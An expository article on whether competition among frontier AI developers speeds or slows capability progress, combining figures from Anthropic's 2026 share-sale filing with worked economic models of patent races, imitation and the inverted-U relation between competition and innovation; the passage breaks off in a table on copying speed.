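# How competition among AI developers affects the pace of frontier AI

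## What the question is and what the terms mean

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors' money, and when one of them makes an advance, the others usually match it within months. People who study the industry disagree about whether this competition makes AI capabilities improve faster or slower than they would if the leading companies held secure positions.

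The argument that competition speeds up AI progress starts with customers, who can switch to whichever model serves them best. A developer that cannot hold a lead has to keep releasing new models or lose its revenue. Anthropic's sales are consistent with this. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate AI, argues that fierce competition and the advantage of moving first together push research spending higher than it would otherwise be.

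The opposing case is that competition can lead developers to invest less in research. A developer pays for research before it sells anything, and if it expects a rival to reproduce the result for less and undercut its price, it may invest less because it may never recover the money. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of AI companies, Narayanan and Kapur argue that running models for customers is unusually close to the textbook case in which sellers of identical goods bid the price down to the cost of producing one more unit.

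The same essay also describes the mechanism the first case relies on. Narayanan and Kapur write that as long as larger training runs keep yielding better models, developers stay on an "upgrade treadmill" and reinvest all their revenue and more. So both sides can accept that imitation is fast. They disagree about whether a lead of a few months earns enough, or attracts enough investment, to pay for the next one.

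### Terms

The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, whether released or internal. A model counts from the day it works, even if only the developer's own researchers use it for months before customers see it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI firms might agree to slow down, includes this gap between internal use and release as a deployment lag, during which a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

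*Pace* means how fast the frontier's capability rises. Developers can release models more often, and more people can use them, without any change in pace. TechCentral.ie reports that Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to many AI models, sent more than half of its text through open models in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. That shift changed who supplied the AI but did not make the best model more capable.

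A *moat* is anything that lets a developer keep its profits when rivals try to match it. Secrecy about training methods, scarce chips, and the difficulty of switching providers can all be moats. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*, reports that the technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks money is the leading labs' only moat. Narayanan and Kapur expect stronger moats to form around products. An AI agent that works with every team in a company picks up unwritten knowledge of how the company runs, and a customer who replaces the agent may lose that knowledge.

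The *imitation lag* is the time between when one developer first achieves a capability and when a rival matches it. If one company's model first becomes able to fix a certain kind of software bug in January and a competitor's model does in May, the lag is four months.

*Appropriability* is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps. Suppose a model saves a law firm $1 million a year and the firm pays the developer $100,000. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, the developer keeps 10 percent. If a rival's copy forces the price down to $20,000, the developer keeps 2 percent, even though the model still saves the firm $1 million a year. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to create enormous value but doubt that developers will capture more than a little of it if they sell only access to models.

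A *spillover* is knowledge produced by one developer that reduces the resources another needs to make progress. For example, when one lab shows that a model gives better answers if it works on a problem for longer, other labs know the approach is worth pursuing, even if they never learn the details. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the leading labs adopted the major methods of recent years, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), at nearly the same time.

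*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might ask a rival's paid service many thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the rival's results without paying for the same research. An *open-weight model* is easier still to imitate, because anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. The Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot are an example. The download might not include the training data or methods, so a competitor can run and adapt the model without knowing how to build a better one.

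### What a frontier developer buys and sells

Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, which the company filed on October 26, 2026, gives an unusually full account of such a business. The largest expense is compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion of this, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Revenue over the same six months came to $16.3 billion. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and individuals can pay a monthly subscription. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of the revenue by reselling Claude through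 their cloud services, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, though all three also build or sell competing models. Anthropic is not unusual in spending heavily on research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has published figures for 2025 in which research compute makes up about 42 percent of expenses at Anthropic, 45 percent at MiniMax and 59 percent at Z.ai, the last two being Chinese developers. (The Anthropic figure rests on press reports from before the filing.)

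The cost of compute for serving customers rises with use, and customers' payments cover it several times over. A developer pays for research compute in advance, regardless of what the model later earns, and an imitator can avoid part of that cost.

Investors therefore matter as much as customers. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total it has raised at $141 billion. Its commitments are far larger. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts for computing capacity worth a total of $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount. Other counts are higher or lower depending on which agreements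 they include.

### Four routes from competition to pace

A simple equation helps to show where competition could act. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the pace of capability at a single lab as

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $F$ is an index of capability and $\dot{F}$ its rate of increase. $K$ is the lab's installed compute and $x$ the share of it that goes to capability research; the rest serves customers or goes to safety research. The term $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research, which rises as better models help to build their successors. The exponent $\varepsilon$ expresses diminishing returns. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. That value is an assumption and Gan does not estimate it from data.

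The incentive to get or stay ahead affects both $x$, the share of compute a developer uses for research, and how much compute it wants. Rivalry raises the reward for research if evenly matched developers earn little and a leader earns a lot, while a secure leader has less to gain from replacing a product that already sells well (economists have formal versions of both arguments). But competition can also reduce the reward. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and energy investment, finds that adding a second developer can make each one's revenue grow more slowly with capability, which lowers the return to further improvement. Competition for market share could also move chips out of research, since Anthropic states in its filing that demand for its models exceeds the compute it has, and chips running experiments can't serve paying customers. Changes in $x$ may also matter less than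 one would expect. In Gan's worked example, a lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to make the same progress, because its stock of compute keeps growing.

Money acts on $K$. The *funding effect* is the rise in research spending that profits, or investors' expectation of profits, make possible. Strong imitation can weaken this effect by cutting margins. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that at a net margin of 5 percent, AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recoup the $4 trillion to $8 trillion of forecast spending on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Rivalry could also attract money if investors want a stake in more than one developer. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic while developing its own models, and Amazon has invested about $18 billion, according to Hindustan Times. A rich, secure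 developer would not have to spend its profits on research, so the funding effect depends partly on the incentive to do so. The effect is also slow because developers order computing capacity in advance. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, so a change in competition can immediately alter how existing chips are used but changes the total number of chips only later.

A developer that learns from rivals' successes and failures can do more productive research because it does not have to repeat their work. But a follower that distils a stronger model gets closer to the frontier without advancing it. The pace rises only if the follower then goes beyond the leader, or the leader speeds up in response. Developers who expect others to copy them may also publish less and guard their methods more closely, which leaves each with less to build on.

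Competition works against speed most obviously because several labs pay for similar experiments and each has only part of the available talent and chips. With Gan's exponent of one half, however, splitting the chips slows each lab less than proportionally. A lab with a third of the compute would advance about 58 percent as fast as a lab with all of it, at the same level of capability and the same research share. Separate labs may also try different approaches, which helps when nobody knows which one will work. The frontier developers also don't divide a fixed supply of chips that one of them would otherwise control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A merger of two labs would pool their chips, but it could leave fewer chips in total if the labs' bidding against each other had been encouraging chipmakers to expand.

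### Number, closeness and ease of copying

"Intense competition" in AI may mean that there are many developers, that they are close in capability, or that they can easily copy one another. One of these can be true without the others. Ten developers might compete while one of them is years ahead. Two might be level without copying each other, because they bought the same chips and hired from the same small pool of researchers. A leader might keep its lead even though its methods are public, because nobody else can afford the compute.

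Developers can be close in two senses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes "crowding", in which developers reach similar overall performance, from "monoculture", in which their models develop the same strengths and weaknesses. Two models with the same average score can have different strengths, in which case some customers will not see one as a replacement for the other. Their developers could then earn comfortable profit margins even while level on a leaderboard.

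Competition can speed up or slow down AI development depending on whether it means more developers or easier copying. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each of them more willing to race, provided that the industry's total risk at a given research share does not grow with the number of labs. If every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow down, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. This second result depends on a danger of catastrophe that all the labs share, but it shows why findings about the number of firms in an industry may not apply to how easily firms copy each other. Policies also affect the two separately, since a merger changes the number of developers and a technical barrier to distillation changes the ease of copying.

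A developer can have a strong moat even if competitors quickly match its model, because customers who have built their work around its products may stay. Fast imitation therefore lowers appropriability only to the extent that customers are willing to switch.

### What would count as evidence

A direct answer would compare how fast frontier AI advanced in two industries that differed only in how secure the leading developers' positions were. No such comparison exists, because there is only one AI industry, and its rivalry, investment and chip supply have all grown together over the past few years.

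The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 set off an investment boom, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. The launch gave other companies reason to fear falling behind, but it also revealed that hundreds of millions of people wanted the product. That demand would have attracted investment even if OpenAI had had no competitors. Nobody can tell from the investment totals how much of the boom came from fear of competitors and how much came from demand.

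The pace of frontier AI is hard to measure because outsiders mostly see released models. A developer under competitive pressure may release models it already has sooner. Progress would then appear faster for a time, even though the best internal models were improving no faster than before.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Economic theory and formal models of AI races can show when competition would speed up research and when it would slow it down, but they cannot establish which of those conditions hold. Forecasting models assign numbers to such assumptions. Statistical studies compare firms or industries that face different levels of competition, usually in fields where research costs and legal protection differ from those in AI. Experimenters can change the rules of a simulated race freely, but the simulation is less realistic. Researchers can also study episodes in the AI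 industry, such as a developer changing its spending after a rival's unexpected success. These episodes are most informative when the news changed beliefs only about the rival, and not about the size of the market or the best way to build a model.

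## The incentive to make a single innovation

A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it expects if it does the research minus the profit it expects if it doesn't. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the economics of competition and innovation, starts from this definition. Competition changes both profits. A developer without close rivals might earn a great deal from a new AI model but would also have kept earning from its old one, while a developer with close rivals might earn little from either.

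### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compares a monopolist with an inventor who serves a competitive industry. The invention reduces the cost of making one unit of a product from $c$ to $c'$. The monopolist faces no potential entrants, and nobody else can invent. In the competitive industry, many firms sell at cost, and the inventor charges all of them a royalty on each unit. Arrow sets aside copying, so the inventor fully controls the invention in both cases.

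Let $P$ be the monopolist's profit before the invention and $P'$ its profit afterwards. Its incentive is $P' - P$. The inventor in the competitive industry has no earlier profit to lose. Economists call an invention "drastic" if even a monopolist using it would charge less than $c$. The old method then can't compete, so the inventor earns all of $P'$, and the monopolist's incentive is smaller by $P$. The weaker incentive of a firm that would displace its own profits is called the *replacement effect*.

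With a smaller invention, the inventor can't charge a royalty above $c - c'$, because its licensees would go back to the old method. It earns $(c - c')x_c$, where $x_c$ is the quantity that customers buy at price $c$. The monopolist raises its output from $x_m$ to $x'_m$. Each extra unit adds less than $c$ to its revenue, since otherwise it would have sold that unit before the invention. So

$$P' - P < c(x'_m - x_m) - c'x'_m + c\,x_m = (c - c')x'_m < (c - c')x_c$$

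The last step holds because the monopolist charges more than $c$ and therefore sells less than the competitive industry.

Suppose customers buy $100 - p$ units at price $p$, and an invention reduces the unit cost from 60 to 50. A monopolist's profit rises from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. An inventor in a competitive industry collects a royalty of 10 on each of 40 units, or 400. If the cost falls to 10 instead, the monopolist gains 1,625 and the inventor 2,025. The difference between their gains is larger (400 rather than 175), but the ratio of the inventor's gain to the monopolist's is smaller (about 1.25 rather than 1.8). Arrow proves that both tendencies hold generally. The replacement effect would therefore reduce a secure AI developer's incentive by the smallest proportion when its next model would earn far more than its current one.

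Today's leading developers differ from Arrow's monopolist because new firms can enter the market with innovations of their own. Arrow considers a temporary monopoly closer to competition in that case. The developers also differ from his competitive inventor because they can't collect a royalty from every rival that uses their ideas. Arrow accepted that monopoly might have an advantage in this respect, since a monopolist may keep more of an invention's value.

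His proof also concerns cheaper ways to make an existing product, whereas AI developers mostly compete to offer a better one. A monopolist with two products can sell the new one to customers who will pay for the best and the old one to everyone else. Gilbert notes that such a monopolist may gain more from a new product than an entrant would. He expects the replacement effect to hold more reliably when the new product makes the old one obsolete. AI models seem to age quickly, judging by how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent ones. But this revenue doesn't measure how many of the old models' customers would have left for a rival if Anthropic had released nothing new.

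### When a rival might get there first

Arrow assumed that the monopolist couldn't lose its market, but in 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled one that could. In their model, the monopolist and a potential entrant both want to patent a new technology, and whichever spends more on research gets the patent.

If the entrant wins, it earns $\pi_E$ in competition with the monopolist's old product, so it will spend up to $\pi_E$. The monopolist earns $\pi_M$ if it wins and only $\pi_I$ if it loses, so it will spend up to $\pi_M - \pi_I$. It outbids the entrant when

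$$\pi_M > \pi_E + \pi_I$$

This condition usually holds, because two competing firms push prices down and earn less together than a monopoly would.

In the example where the unit cost falls from 60 to 50, an entrant with the patent would charge just under 60 and earn 400, while the old monopolist would earn nothing. If the monopolist won the patent instead, it would earn 625. The invention is therefore worth 225 to a monopolist with no rival, 400 to an entrant, and 625 to a monopolist that would otherwise lose its market. With a drastic invention, the monopolist and the entrant would each spend up to the same amount, because the old technology would not limit the winner's price.

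The result depends on the monopolist being able to guarantee that it wins by spending more. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) instead assumes that research spending only improves a firm's chances, and finds that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning from its old product until somebody succeeds. Gilbert replies that this holds for drastic inventions but not for all smaller ones. He constructs plausible examples in which the old technology remains a close substitute for the new and the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the entrant.

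The monopolist also has less reason to outspend a rival if it can buy the invention afterwards. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) shows that when firms can transfer patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the patent race.

Frontier AI fits the original model poorly because no developer has a monopoly to protect. There are several incumbents, and a developer that beats one rival to a capability still has to compete with the others. But the argument still shows why the replacement effect can disappear. A firm doesn't sacrifice its old profits by innovating if a rival would soon have taken them anyway.

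### Schumpeter's argument about finance

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms, many of them with considerable market power, were responsible for much of technological progress. In *Competition and Innovation*, Shapiro (2012) finds Schumpeter arguing both that the prospect of temporary market power gives firms an incentive to innovate and that large established firms can more easily pay for research.

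A firm with high profits can fund research from its own income, but one that barely covers its costs has to persuade outsiders to pay. This matters because investors don't fund every project that is worth its expected cost. Arrow, whom economists usually cast as Schumpeter's opponent, gives reasons for this.

The success of a research project depends on both luck and its managers' decisions, and investors find it hard to tell these apart. If investors protect managers against failure, they weaken the managers' incentive to succeed. Selling shares spreads the risk among many investors, but managers then receive less of the reward for good decisions.

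Knowledge is also difficult to sell. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. An AI developer seeking investment in a promising training method has a similar problem, since it can either explain the method to investors and risk a leak or ask them to trust its record.

Arrow thought that large corporations could partly avoid these problems by running many projects, each small compared with the company's revenue, so that the successes would pay for the failures. Anthropic can't easily do this. Tom's Hardware estimates that its spending on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026 came to at least 36 percent of its revenue. Google is closer to what Arrow had in mind because it has a large advertising business.

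Shapiro believes that the financing argument has become much less important because capital markets, including venture capital, are so developed. The experience of AI developers largely supports his view. Investors funded Anthropic long before it made an operating profit, though they presumably expected profits later. Outside capital can cover a developer's losses for years, but if investors came to believe rivals would copy every advance before it paid for itself, they would have little reason to keep funding the research. Large internal profits would then matter again, because a company can spend its own money on projects that outsiders won't back.

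### A worked example

Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, explains how Arrow and Schumpeter can both be right. Competition before an innovation encourages research because it reduces what a firm earns without innovating, but competition afterwards discourages research because it reduces what the firm earns if it succeeds. Fast-moving rivals in AI reduce both kinds of earnings, so they encourage research in one way and discourage it in the other.

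Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until rivals copy it and price competition eliminates the profit. The old model earns $0.6 billion a month if nobody threatens it, and nothing if a rival overtakes it. For simplicity, money next year is worth as much as money today.

A threatened developer will earn nothing if it keeps its old model, so everything the new model earns is a gain. If rivals take four months to copy the new model, the developer gains $4 billion and invests. If they take two months, it gains only $2 billion and doesn't invest.

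A secure developer would have earned $0.6 billion a month anyway, so the new model adds only $0.4 billion a month. The developer invests if its hold on the market lasts twelve months but not if it lasts six.

| Developer | Months of profit | Gain per month ($bn) | Total gain ($bn) | Spends $3bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Threatened | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Secure | 12 | 0.4 | 4.8 | Yes |
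| Secure | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | No |

People can agree about how firms decide whether to innovate and still disagree about whether competition speeds up AI, only because they disagree about how long profits last. Someone who believes it does might assume that an innovation earns profits for four months if the developer is threatened by rivals and six if it is secure, while someone who believes the opposite might assume two months and twelve.

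The threatened developer needs three months of profit to recover its costs, and the secure developer needs seven and a half. Security therefore gives an equal incentive only if it makes profits last two and a half times as long. That ratio depends on how much more the new model earns than the old one. If the old model earned only $0.1 billion a month, the secure developer would gain $0.9 billion a month from replacing it and would recover its costs in 3.3 months. When each model earns far more than the last, security weakens the incentive only slightly, and the speed of copying matters more.

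Copying also affects whether a rival is a real threat. A rival that faces the same costs and expects others to copy its model within two months won't build it either. The incumbent's old model then keeps earning $0.6 billion a month, and two months with a new one would add only $0.8 billion, so neither firm invests. Since AI developers are still investing, either copying takes long enough for them to profit or they expect a model to bring benefits beyond its own sales, such as help in building its successor.

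A moat can weaken the incentive to innovate even if it protects profits. Shapiro argues that firms have less reason to innovate when customers rarely switch, because few sales depend on having the better product. Suppose loyal customers would still pay the threatened developer $0.3 billion a month after a rival overtook it. A new model would then add only $0.7 billion a month, or $2.8 billion over four months, which is less than it would cost, so the developer doesn't build it. Secrecy about methods has a different effect, because it delays copying without making customers more loyal to an outdated model.

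The incentive to innovate also depends on the cost of copying. Gilbert describes a case in which two firms with the same technology would compete until neither made a profit. If one firm already has the technology, a second could not recover the cost of the research needed to match it, so the first firm is safe without a patent. Distillation weakens this protection because a follower that can match a model cheaply needs only a little revenue to make copying worthwhile.

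### Races for a single prize

The developers in this example know that their research will succeed. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) considers $n$ identical firms that compete to be first but don't know when they will succeed. Each firm spends a sum $x$ at the start, which gives it an *arrival rate* $h(x)$, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if no firm has made it yet. A firm with an arrival rate of 0.05 a month would take 20 months on average to make the discovery.

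The first firm to succeed receives a prize worth $V$ on the day of discovery, and the others receive nothing. If $a$ is the combined arrival rate of a firm's rivals and $r$ is the interest rate, its expected payoff is

$$\frac{V\,h(x)}{a + h(x) + r} - x$$

If the interest rate is zero, the fraction multiplying $V$ is the firm's chance of winning. A firm with a better than even chance would respond to stronger rivals by spending more to protect its position. But when two or more identical firms compete, none has a better than even chance. Another rival makes it less likely that a little extra spending will decide the race, so each firm spends less.

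Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, change how firms pay. Each pays a fixed cost $F$ to enter and then spends at a rate $x$ until someone wins. The payoff becomes

$$\frac{V\,h(x) - x}{a + h(x) + r} - F$$

Now a new rival makes each firm spend faster. To see why, call the fraction $J$, which is the value of a place in the race once the firm has paid $F$. The firm chooses the spending rate at which

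$$h'(x)\,(V - J) = 1$$

where $h'(x)$ is the increase in the arrival rate from spending slightly more. Success gives the firm $V$, but it also ends a race in which its place was worth $J$. More rivals make that place less valuable, so the firm gains more by finishing the race. The replacement effect works in a similar way, since a firm invests more when it has less to lose from changing its current situation.

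In both models the expected time until the first discovery is $1/(n\,h(x))$, which falls as firms join the race, as long as firms don't react too strongly to one another's spending. In Loury's model each firm spends less as more join, but the additional firms more than make up for it.

A numerical example shows that the two models' predictions differ less than they seem to. Suppose the prize is worth $16 billion, there is no interest or entry fee, and a firm's arrival rate rises with the square root of its spending, so quadrupling spending doubles the rate. Research productivity in each model is set so that two firms would take 12 months on average to make the innovation.

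| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loury: total spending per firm | $2.0bn | $1.5bn |
| Loury: expected time to discovery | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Lee and Wilde: monthly spending per firm | $0.22bn | $0.37bn |
| Lee and Wilde: expected total spending per firm | $2.7bn | $1.7bn |
| Lee and Wilde: expected time to discovery | 12 months | 4.7 months |

In both models, each firm expects to spend less in total when there are four firms. Under Lee and Wilde's assumption, however, it spends faster because the race ends sooner. AI developers pay for research in both ways. A computing contract that a developer can't cancel resembles Loury's initial payment, while a developer that can move chips from research to serving customers when a race ends is closer to Lee and Wilde's firms.

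The prediction that more firms bring an earlier discovery depends heavily on the assumptions that one firm wins the whole prize, that the prize's size doesn't depend on the number of firms, and that nobody can copy the discovery. In AI, several developers often reach a capability within months of one another and then compete on price, so extra rivals would reduce the value of being first. In the numerical example, the discovery still comes sooner with four firms than with two if the prize shrinks by half, but it comes later if the prize shrinks by more than about 67 percent in Loury's model or 61 percent in Lee and Wilde's.

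In both models, a new firm also adds to the total amount of research without making research more expensive for the others. But if developers compete for a limited supply of chips and researchers, some of the newcomer's research displaces its rivals' research. The models also treat firms' successes as independent, so each additional firm brings a separate chance of an early discovery. But developers that all pursue the same approach may get stuck on the same problem.

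*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a theoretical study of companies developing a dangerous technology, describes the early models of these races as having a single investment choice. Firms in these models therefore can't respond to news about their rivals. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that past research also doesn't improve a firm's current chances, so no firm can pull ahead. An AI developer, by contrast, keeps its AI models, code and experimental results from one month to the next. If research builds up in this way and success is fairly predictable, a follower that is far enough behind may give up. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that can stay in front by blocking its rivals' wind, without putting up more sail.

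## Leaders, followers and imitation when innovation repeats

Models of a race for a single prize leave out two features of the AI industry. Developers rarely start from equal positions, and no discovery ends the contest, so a developer that wins one round soon has to defend its lead. When innovation repeats, copying affects the reward for success and also changes the gap between leader and follower, which in turn affects how hard each of them works.

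### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes a race between two firms that each spend the same fixed amount on research every month. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research, and one firm starts slightly earlier. Either firm would expect a profit if it were alone, but both would expect a loss if neither ever gave up.

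The later firm drops out at once, however short its rival's head start. Suppose that, while both are in the race, a firm expects to profit from continuing if it has at least a year's experience and to lose money if it has less. (In the full model, this threshold also depends on the rival's experience.) If the leader started a week earlier, it reaches the threshold first and will certainly stay from then on. The follower, still a week short, would lose money by staying, so it will leave. It can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for a year of research first. Economists call this *preemption*. It happens even if the follower's chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

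Preemption slows progress in this model, because only one firm is left searching and it can't search any faster. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A leader can therefore be secure in practice even when other firms could enter.

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows this by dividing the research into two stages, such as finding a promising idea and then developing it. A follower with less experience in the first stage may still find the idea first. Its chance of winning then jumps above the leader's, and the former leader may quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower drops out at the start, competes for a while, or stays until one firm completes the first stage. An AI developer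 with weaker models could similarly hope to find a new training method first.

When firms see what rivals are doing only after a delay, a follower can also stay in the race, because it may catch up before the leader notices and responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead becomes decisive again. Secrecy about progress may therefore keep more firms competing, whereas secrecy about methods makes copying slower.

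Several AI developers have kept spending heavily while behind. If this model applies to them, they must expect either that more than one developer can profit or that they have a real chance of taking the lead.

### Effort and distance

In the preemption model a firm can only stay or leave, but in others it can choose how hard to work. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, analyses a kind of tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. Greater effort makes a player more likely to complete its next stage soon. The players compete hard only when they are close. Once one leads, both work much less hard, though neither stops until the race is over.

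*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

When two firms are level, one success makes either of them the favourite. A firm far ahead will probably win anyway, so another success changes little, and a firm far behind needs several successes before its rival has many more. Copying that narrows the gap should therefore make both firms work harder. But this assumes that followers can catch up during the race but can't copy the final discovery, so the prize stays the same size. AI developers can be copied at both stages, so rivals may also compete away the winner's profits.

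### A race without a finishing line

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2001) replaces the final prize with profits that firms earn throughout the race. It models an economy with many industries, each with two firms. Every successful innovation cuts a firm's costs by the same proportion, called a step. An industry is *level* if both firms have the same technology and *unlevel* if one is ahead. A follower must draw level before it can take the lead, but it can do so with a single success, however far behind it is.

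Each firm chooses a research rate $x$, the average number of successes a year if it keeps up that effort. Research costs $\beta x^2/2$ a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. A follower can also catch up by copying, at rate $h$, without spending anything. If it does research at rate $x_{-1}$, it catches up at rate $x_{-1}+h$, and the average imitation lag is $1/(x_{-1}+h)$ years.

Let $V_1$, $V_0$ and $V_{-1}$ be the value of being one step ahead, level and one step behind, counting all future profits and research costs. Firms do research in proportion to what a success would gain them:

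$$x_0 = \frac{V_1 - V_0}{\beta}, \qquad x_{-1} = \frac{V_0 - V_{-1}}{\beta}$$

Here $x_0$ is the research rate of each firm in a level industry.

Aghion and colleagues measure competition by how readily customers switch between the two firms' products. If customers never switched, a firm would earn the same whether it was ahead or behind, so neither firm would do research. As switching becomes easier, level firms push each other's prices down and earn less. A leader loses less, and may even gain, so level firms have more reason to get ahead. This is the *escape-competition effect*. It is similar to having no replacement effect, because a firm with little profit has little to lose by innovating.

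The same change can discourage followers. If firms that are level with each other earn almost nothing, a follower gains little immediate profit by catching up. It still does some research, because it has to catch up before it can lead.

### The inverted U

The model has a simple solution when a leader can't get more than one step ahead. Aghion and colleagues use this case to approximate very large innovations, where a leader already earns nearly as much as it ever could and so has almost no reason to continue. Write $\pi_1$, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{-1}$ for the annual profits of a leader, a level firm and a follower, before research costs, and $r$ for the interest rate. The research rates then satisfy

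$$\frac{x_0^2}{2} + (r+h)\,x_0 = \frac{\pi_1 - \pi_0}{\beta}$$

$$\frac{x_{-1}^2}{2} + (r+h+x_0)\,x_{-1} = \frac{\pi_0 - \pi_{-1}}{\beta} + \frac{x_0^2}{2}$$

In the first equation, copying has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Both make a level firm care less about the profits of leading, because copying ends those profits sooner and a higher interest rate makes future money worth less.

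The pace also depends on how often firms are level. A level industry becomes unlevel at rate $2x_0$, since either firm may succeed, and an unlevel one becomes level at rate $x_{-1}+h$. If $\mu_0$ is the share of industries that are level in the long run, the two flows must balance:

$$2x_0\,\mu_0 = (x_{-1}+h)(1-\mu_0)$$

The frontier advances only in level industries, because a follower that catches up discovers nothing new and a leader does no research. The average number of advances per industry each year is therefore

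$$2x_0\,\mu_0 = \frac{2x_0\,(x_{-1}+h)}{2x_0 + x_{-1}+h}$$

For a single industry such as AI, $\mu_0$ can instead mean the share of time that its two firms spend level.

Suppose a leader earns \$2 billion a year, a follower earns nothing, and research at a rate of one success a year costs \$0.5 billion a year. The interest rate is zero, and copying alone would close a gap in 20 months on average ($h = 0.6$). Stronger competition reduces the earnings of firms that are level with each other.

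| Annual profit of each level firm | Level firm's research rate | Follower's research rate | Share of time level | Frontier advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0bn | 0.94 | 0.75 | 42% | 0.785 |
| $0.5bn | 1.23 | 0.59 | 33% | 0.804 |
| $0 | 1.49 | 0.48 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, the pace of innovation rises and then falls, a pattern economists often call the *inverted U*. When competition is weak, firms that are level do little research and so stay level for longer, which means that a stronger incentive to pull ahead has a large effect on the pace. Under fierce competition, one firm soon gets ahead, and most of the time further progress depends on a follower with little incentive to catch up.

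In this example, though, the curve is almost flat. Between the first row and the last, level firms increase their research rate by 59 percent and followers reduce theirs by 37 percent, but the pace never varies by more than about 2 percent. Which effect is larger depends on how easy copying is. Without copying, the same increase in competition would lower the pace from 0.76 to 0.69 advances a year. If copying alone closed a gap in six months, the increase in competition would raise the pace from 0.66 to 0.93, because followers would catch up quickly even with little research of their own.

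The example follows the simpler model that Aghion and Howitt published with three other economists in 2005, in which firms compete less when they can collude to keep prices up. The inverted U is that paper's central result. The earlier paper's results are more favourable to competition. In that paper, Aghion and colleagues allow leads of any length and choose numbers that roughly match the American economy after the Second World War. Each innovation then cuts costs by about 12 percent, and more competition almost always raises growth. They find that more competition eventually lowers growth only when innovations are far larger than the data on growth and research spending suggest, and copying isn't too easy.

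Vickers's thesis also includes a model of repeated races in which intense competition for customers can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can let the lead change hands. The intensity of competition can therefore change how many close rivals there are, and fierce competition can eventually end the close rivalry that made firms work hard.

### How much copying is too much

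Copying reduces every firm's research in the step-by-step model, but it also brings firms level more often. Suppose level firms earn \$0.5 billion each, the speed of copying varies, and the rest of the example stays the same.

| Average time for copying alone to close a gap | Average imitation lag | Level firm's research rate | Share of time level | Frontier advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
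| Never | 13.1 months | 1.73 | 21% | 0.72 |
| 20 months | 10.1 months | 1.23 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 10 months | 7.5 months | 0.91 | 47% | 0.85 |
| 6 months | 5.3 months | 0.65 | 64% | 0.82 |
| 2 months | 2.0 months | 0.24 | 93% | 0.45 |

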